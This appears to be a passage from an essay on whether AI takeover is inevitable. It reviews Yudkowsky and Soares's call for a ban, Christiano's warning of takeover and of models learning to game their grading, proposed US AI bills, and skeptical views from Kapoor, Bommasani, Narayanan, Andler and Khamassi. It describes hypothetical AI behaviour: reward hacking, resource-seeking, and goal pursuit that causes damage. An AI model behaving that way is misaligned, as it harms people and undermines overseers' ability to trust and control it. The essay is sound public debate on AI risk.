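Most AI safety researchers think the danger is serious but depends on what people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make that condition explicit in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their forecast is as dark as Truong's, but it applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. They argue that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody knows how to choose the goals it will end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

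Truong might agree with nearly all of this, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite practical conclusion. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of advanced chips and governments willing to use force if necessary to uphold it. They take encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons, because many people in the mid-twentieth century expected a nuclear war that governments have so far avoided. Their argument implies that neither player in the race can get the 4.

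Many of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues find "everyone dies" too certain. The main disagreement is about alignment. If researchers can learn to shape what AIs pursue, or at least notice in time when those aims have gone wrong, then somebody could build very powerful systems without everyone dying. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are nowhere near good enough for this, so they put nearly all their hope in law. Those who think the methods can improve have reason to work on alignment and on evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves before many people depend on it.

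Some of the more hopeful researchers are still alarmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His timescale is much shorter than any that Lambert or Besnier attributes to Truong, but his warning is not fatalistic, because he described a fault in how people train these systems, and people can train them differently.

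Whether they will do so in time depends partly on law. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared the main proposals before the US Congress in "The strongest AI bills yet". All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is weaker and would set no binding federal safety standards.

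Liability works like the fine in the race, and a limit on the growth of capabilities comes close to an order to slow down. But a fatalist could point out that none of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, half of Christiano's three years, and an American law would not bind a laboratory in China. These are good reasons to doubt that the bills would be enough, but they don't show that nothing could be, since Congress could shorten the delay and governments could negotiate about the rest.

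### Doubts about a takeover

Some critics reject the forecast itself. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

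If they are right, there is more time to act than Christiano fears. This doesn't refute Truong, who sets no deadline. But it weakens the fatalist view that the process moves faster than any institution, because on their account it can only advance through institutions.

In France, the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi take a similar view in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025). They expect that within years or decades people may face "overpowered" AI, which gives correct answers they could neither have found themselves nor explain. But they consider it exaggerated to fear that such systems will be truly superhuman and will use their intelligence to subjugate or eradicate our species. Some of their evidence, such as talk of language models reaching a plateau, looks weaker now than it did in October 2025, but their main argument concerns autonomy and doesn't depend on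 that evidence.

An "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck chooses its own route and movements, but its operator chose the mission. Andler and Khamassi call this derived autonomy. They think an AI would be a real danger to humanity as a whole only if it had original autonomy, the ability to set its own final goals, and they find it hard to say concretely what that would mean.

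Their own examples suggest that derived autonomy alone could be dangerous. They describe a robot that is told to move an object as fast as possible and throws it, breaking it. The damage came from how the robot chose to pursue a goal that a human had given it. A far more capable system could do far more damage in the same way, for instance by gathering money or computing power that would help with almost any task.

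Andler and Khamassi also explain why people might keep giving machines more freedom. If the exit of a large maze lies to the north, but the only route first goes a long way south, a programmer who rewards robots for getting closer to the exit will weed out the ones on the right path. Robots do better when they also get a bonus for trying something new. Hard problems call for machines that explore in ways their makers didn't foresee. Competing companies that want their problems solved therefore all have a motive to loosen control.

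They think the few people who control AI are the more likely threat. The heads of the industry have nearly unlimited power, they write, and the loudest warnings about extinction often come from people who profit from the technology. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whom they cite, sees the warnings as marketing and as an attempt to become indispensable to governments as experts. That may be true of some executives, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut the industry down.

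The same suspicion applies better to fatalism, because if the Successor is coming anyway, nobody has to answer for building it. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025), a French online review, recalls the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's complaint that advertisers had taken over scientists' metaphors about thinking machines, which served to hide decision-makers "behind the anonymity of the machine". Besnier quotes the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thinks today's engineers want their creations to surprise them and are sorcerer's apprentices by vocation. If he is right, the loss of control is partly a choice, and others can object to it.

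Truong could answer that his network had no decision-makers to hide. That was a reasonable view of the internet of 2001, which grew because millions of people and firms connected to it. It is much less true of the most advanced AI, which a handful of companies develop in very large data centres. Their directors decide what to train next, and a government that wanted to stop them could identify them. Models that developers have already published are harder to deal with, because the directors cannot recall the copies.
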